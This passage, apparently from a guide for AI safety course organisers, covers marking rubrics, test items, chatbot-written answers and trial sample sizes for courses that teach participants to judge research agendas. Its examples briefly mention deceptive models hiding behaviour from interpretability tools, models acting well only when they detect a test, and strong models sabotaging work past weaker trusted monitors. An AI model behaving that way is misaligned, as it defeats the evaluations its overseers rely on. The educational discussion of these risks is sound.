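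These scores are useful for starting a discussion but almost useless as grades. A sensible 70% forecast will be wrong three times in ten. A course would need about 194 yes-or-no predictions from a participant who is right 60% of the time to have an 80% chance of telling her from one who guesses. It is more useful to ask which step of a participant's reasoning the result contradicts. Two participants might correctly predict the negative result, one because the autoencoder might throw away information the classifier needs, and the other because she thinks interpretability never works. The first reason is good, but the second is bad because the winning probe is also an interpretability method.

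The results also don't settle whether the agenda is worth pursuing. Smith and colleagues didn't conclude that sparse autoencoders were useless. Later in 2025, Neel Nanda and others at DeepMind argued for more pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and use whatever method works best on it. A participant could reasonably think more highly of the agenda after this change.

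The session can end by asking whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, a question that was still open in 2026. In a poll reported in CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of the online voters agreed that they will. A panel of 14 researchers was quite divided, and its average answer was close to neutral, at 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. The panel wasn't representative, since nearly half of its members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering. One panellist thought the tools would fail only if developers put strong training pressure on a model or gave it a lot of influence over training. Participants can design an experiment to test that claim and say which result would change their minds.

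Some participants will already know how the case turned out. The facilitator should ask in advance who does, and leave their predictions out of the scores. More people will learn the outcome of any published case over time, so a course that runs for several years needs new cases. Forecasting unfinished experiments would solve this problem, but few results arrive within a six-week course.

### Marking the reasoning

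Most assignments will have no later result to check, and a marker can then assess only the reasoning. A short rubric will do.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route from research to safety | Missing | Has a gap | Clear enough to show where it could break |
| Critical assumption | None, or one that both agendas share | Named | Named, with a reason why it might fail |
| Evidence | None, or only other people's opinions | Relevant, but would not change the verdict | Says what result would change the verdict |
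| Rival agenda | Ignored or misrepresented | Described fairly | Compared at the point where the two differ |

The agenda that the participant prefers earns no points. Suppose the question is whether a funder should spend its next grant on interpretability or on black-box evaluations. Here is a weak answer, made up for illustration:

> Interpretability is the better choice. It was the most popular agenda among experts, and it addresses the underlying problem, while evaluations only measure behaviour. A deceptive model could pass every test and misbehave after release. Interpretability is at an early stage and may not be ready in time, but the benefit would be enormous.

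The answer gets 2 points out of 8. One is for the route, because the reader can guess that developers would find the deception and hold the model back, even though the answer leaves this out. The other is for a fair description of what is wrong with evaluations. "May not be ready in time" doesn't count as a critical assumption because it is true of nearly all research. The experts' votes don't count as evidence.

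Compare this one, also made up:

> I'd fund evaluations. Both agendas have to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Evaluations can do that only if the model can't tell a test from real use. I think replaying real users' requests can keep the two indistinguishable for a few more years. If models could pick out the replayed requests much more often than chance, I'd switch to interpretability, because it doesn't depend on hiding the test from the model. Companies already run their own tests, so I'd pay only for tests by outsiders.

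This answer gets 7. It loses a point on the route because the participant doesn't say who acts when a model fails a test. The score would stay the same even if an expert thought the conclusion was wrong. The answer is also much easier to give feedback on. Some models can already tell when they are being tested, so the facilitator can show her a recent result and ask whether her condition for switching has been met. If it has and she doesn't switch, she should be able to explain why.

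Kahneman and Klein's second condition suggests returning answers within days, while participants still remember their reasoning. One comment on the lowest-scoring row and a request for a revision are probably enough. The revision often shows more than the original score, because a participant who has only rehearsed the material tends to add a sentence and change nothing else.

However, participants who have seen this rubric will learn to include an assumption and a condition for switching, whether or not these matter to their conclusion. To find out whether they can judge agendas, and not just fill in the rubric, the course has to give them a case they haven't prepared for. Two people should also mark a sample of answers independently. If their totals often differ by more than a point or two, the descriptions in the rubric are too vague.

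### Two items that separate evaluation from rehearsal

One test asks participants to assess an agenda that the course left out. They get 40 minutes and two pages of facts about the agenda, with no list of its strengths or weaknesses. One option from Arb Research's catalogue is hyperstition studies. Researchers in this area suspect that stories about dangerous AI in training data teach models to behave like the AI in the stories. They want to measure this effect, then add better stories to the data or remove bad ones.

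The item works well because the agenda resembles data filtering, which many courses cover. A participant who relies on rehearsed arguments will probably repeat the familiar objection that a model can look up missing knowledge later. That objection hardly applies here, because the worry is about how the model sees itself, not what it knows. Someone who evaluates the agenda should find a more relevant assumption, such as the assumption that the stories' effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The pack has to explain that such training exists, or the item will mostly measure who already knew about it.

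One test changes a critical assumption of a familiar agenda. Suppose the course taught that developers can control a strong model by having a weaker, trusted model check its work. Participants first estimate the probability that this would prevent a serious incident at a particular company over the next two years. Later, they answer again after learning one new fact. In one version of the test, they learn that researchers have found that every model weak enough to trust misses most of the strong model's deliberate sabotage. In another, they learn that a famous laboratory has announced that it will work on control.

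The news about sabotage should lower the estimate a lot, and the announcement should barely move it. These invented answers show why both versions are needed.

| | First estimate | After the news about sabotage | After the announcement | Difference between the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 25% | 62% | 33 points |
| Ben | 60% | 57% | 60% | 3 points |
| Chloe | 60% | 30% | 85% | 5 points |

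The last column is the size of the shift after the news about sabotage minus the size of the shift after the announcement. Ben repeats the course's verdict whatever he hears. Chloe reacts strongly to everything, and would look as good as Ana if the test included only the sabotage version. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check on their model by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and found that the names did not mislead the model into favouring those ideas.

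Participants who see both versions side by side will guess what the test is about. It is better to use a different agenda for each version, or to give each version to a random half of the group and compare the averages. A few participants will have good reasons for an unusual answer, such as expecting the famous laboratory to bring in enough money to fix the problem, so markers should read the explanations as well as the numbers.

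### Answers written by language models

Course organisers should assume that a current chatbot can write an answer that scores well on the rubric, especially if a participant pastes in the rubric. The signs of rehearsal discussed earlier won't reliably reveal chatbot use, since the participant can ask for an answer that avoids them.

The results of Si and colleagues suggest a more specific problem, that readers can overrate a model's proposals. Experts gave the model's untested ideas 6.0 for expected effectiveness and the human ones 4.8, but the advantage disappeared after about 100 hours of work on each idea. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and newer models may have better ideas. They may also be better at making weak ideas look good, and a marker can't spend 100 hours testing each proposal.

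Marking with a language model would save time, but it could reward the wrong things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarises earlier findings that model-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. It also notes that models' reliability as judges varies a lot between tasks, so people have to check it against human ratings each time. A model marking agenda comparisons might then reward a list of correct technical objections and overlook that the participant never said whether the agenda is worth pursuing.

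The simplest remedy is to have participants do both test items under supervision, in a room or on a monitored call, with the reading pack and no other help. A ten-minute conversation also lets the facilitator change an assumption on the spot, which isn't possible with a written answer. The facilitator might ask a participant to explain their chain of steps without notes, then say that one step has failed and ask what happens to the conclusion. Participants who don't understand their own submission will struggle quickly.

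Neither method shows who first thought of the argument. A participant may have learnt it from a chatbot the night before and understood it completely, which is a good result for most courses. Conversations also favour people who are fluent and calm, so the questions should be the same for everyone, and a second person should score a recording. Ten-minute conversations with a cohort of eight take 80 minutes in total, which a volunteer facilitator can manage once or twice in a course but not every week.

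Courses can also use chatbots openly. The facilitator gives everyone the same case for an agenda, written by a chatbot, and asks them to identify its weakest step, explain their choice and suggest a way to test that step. Since nobody gets credit for fluent writing, participants have to practise finding a weakness in a text that sounds convincing. This works best during the session, because participants could otherwise ask another chatbot for help.

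### A trial

Even high scores on both test items wouldn't show that the exercise had improved anyone's judgement. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to the exercise or to another activity that takes the same time.

A reasonable trial gives every cohort the same readings and nine hours of sessions over six weeks. Half the cohorts spend the sessions comparing agendas. The others write summaries of the same agendas, explain them to each other and correct mistakes. Everyone then takes a factual quiz and both test items under supervision, and two markers score the answers without knowing which group each person was in. The researchers should randomise whole cohorts, because people who discuss agendas together can't receive different treatments. They should also write down in advance which score is the main outcome.

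The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

1. *People per group, if everyone were independent.* The formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5², which gives about 63. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation raises the number to 64.
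2. *Allowance for cohorts.* Members of a cohort influence each other and share a facilitator, so their scores will be somewhat alike and eight people provide less information than eight strangers. If the correlation within cohorts is 0.05, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35. That makes 86.4, or 87 people.
3. *Allowance for dropouts.* If 74% stay to the end, which is the attendance figure in BlueDot's 2024 retrospective, the trial has to enrol 87 ÷ 0.74 = 117.6, or 118 people per group.

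This means 15 cohorts of eight in each group, or 240 people in total. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and at 0.10 each group would need 148 people. But dropouts leave smaller cohorts, so the allowance of 1.35 is slightly too generous.

The assumed effect of 0.5 matters much more, and it is probably optimistic. In earlier research, comparing cases had an average advantage of 0.37 over studying the same cases one after the other, and 0.22 on tests taken on a later day. By the same calculation, detecting an effect of 0.37 would take about 210 people per group, and detecting 0.22 would take almost 600. If the true effect is 0.22, the trial with 118 per group has only about a one in four chance of detecting it. A null result would then be very weak evidence, and the organisers shouldn't report it as proof that the exercise doesn't work.

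A test at the start would reduce the number of participants needed. If people's scores before and after the course have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first score lowers that number by roughly 36%, from almost 600 to about 380. The two tests have to use different agendas, or participants will remember their answers.

Enrolling extra people makes up for the number of dropouts, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when dropouts differ from those who stay. If the comparison exercise is harder and its weaker participants leave, the rest will have a higher average score even if they learnt nothing. The researchers should therefore invite everybody to the final test, including those who stopped coming, and analyse people in the group they were assigned to.

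If the exercise trains evaluation, its participants should score higher than the summary writers on both test items. If they score higher only on agendas that the course covered, that suggests they rehearsed those agendas rather than learned to evaluate. The summary writers could also score higher on the factual quiz, and instructors would then have to decide how much knowledge to give up for better judgement.

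A course with two cohorts can't run this trial, but it can try out the items, check whether its markers agree, and publish the scores without names. Courses that used the same items could then pool their cohorts, and a few organisations could realistically reach 30 cohorts in a year or two.
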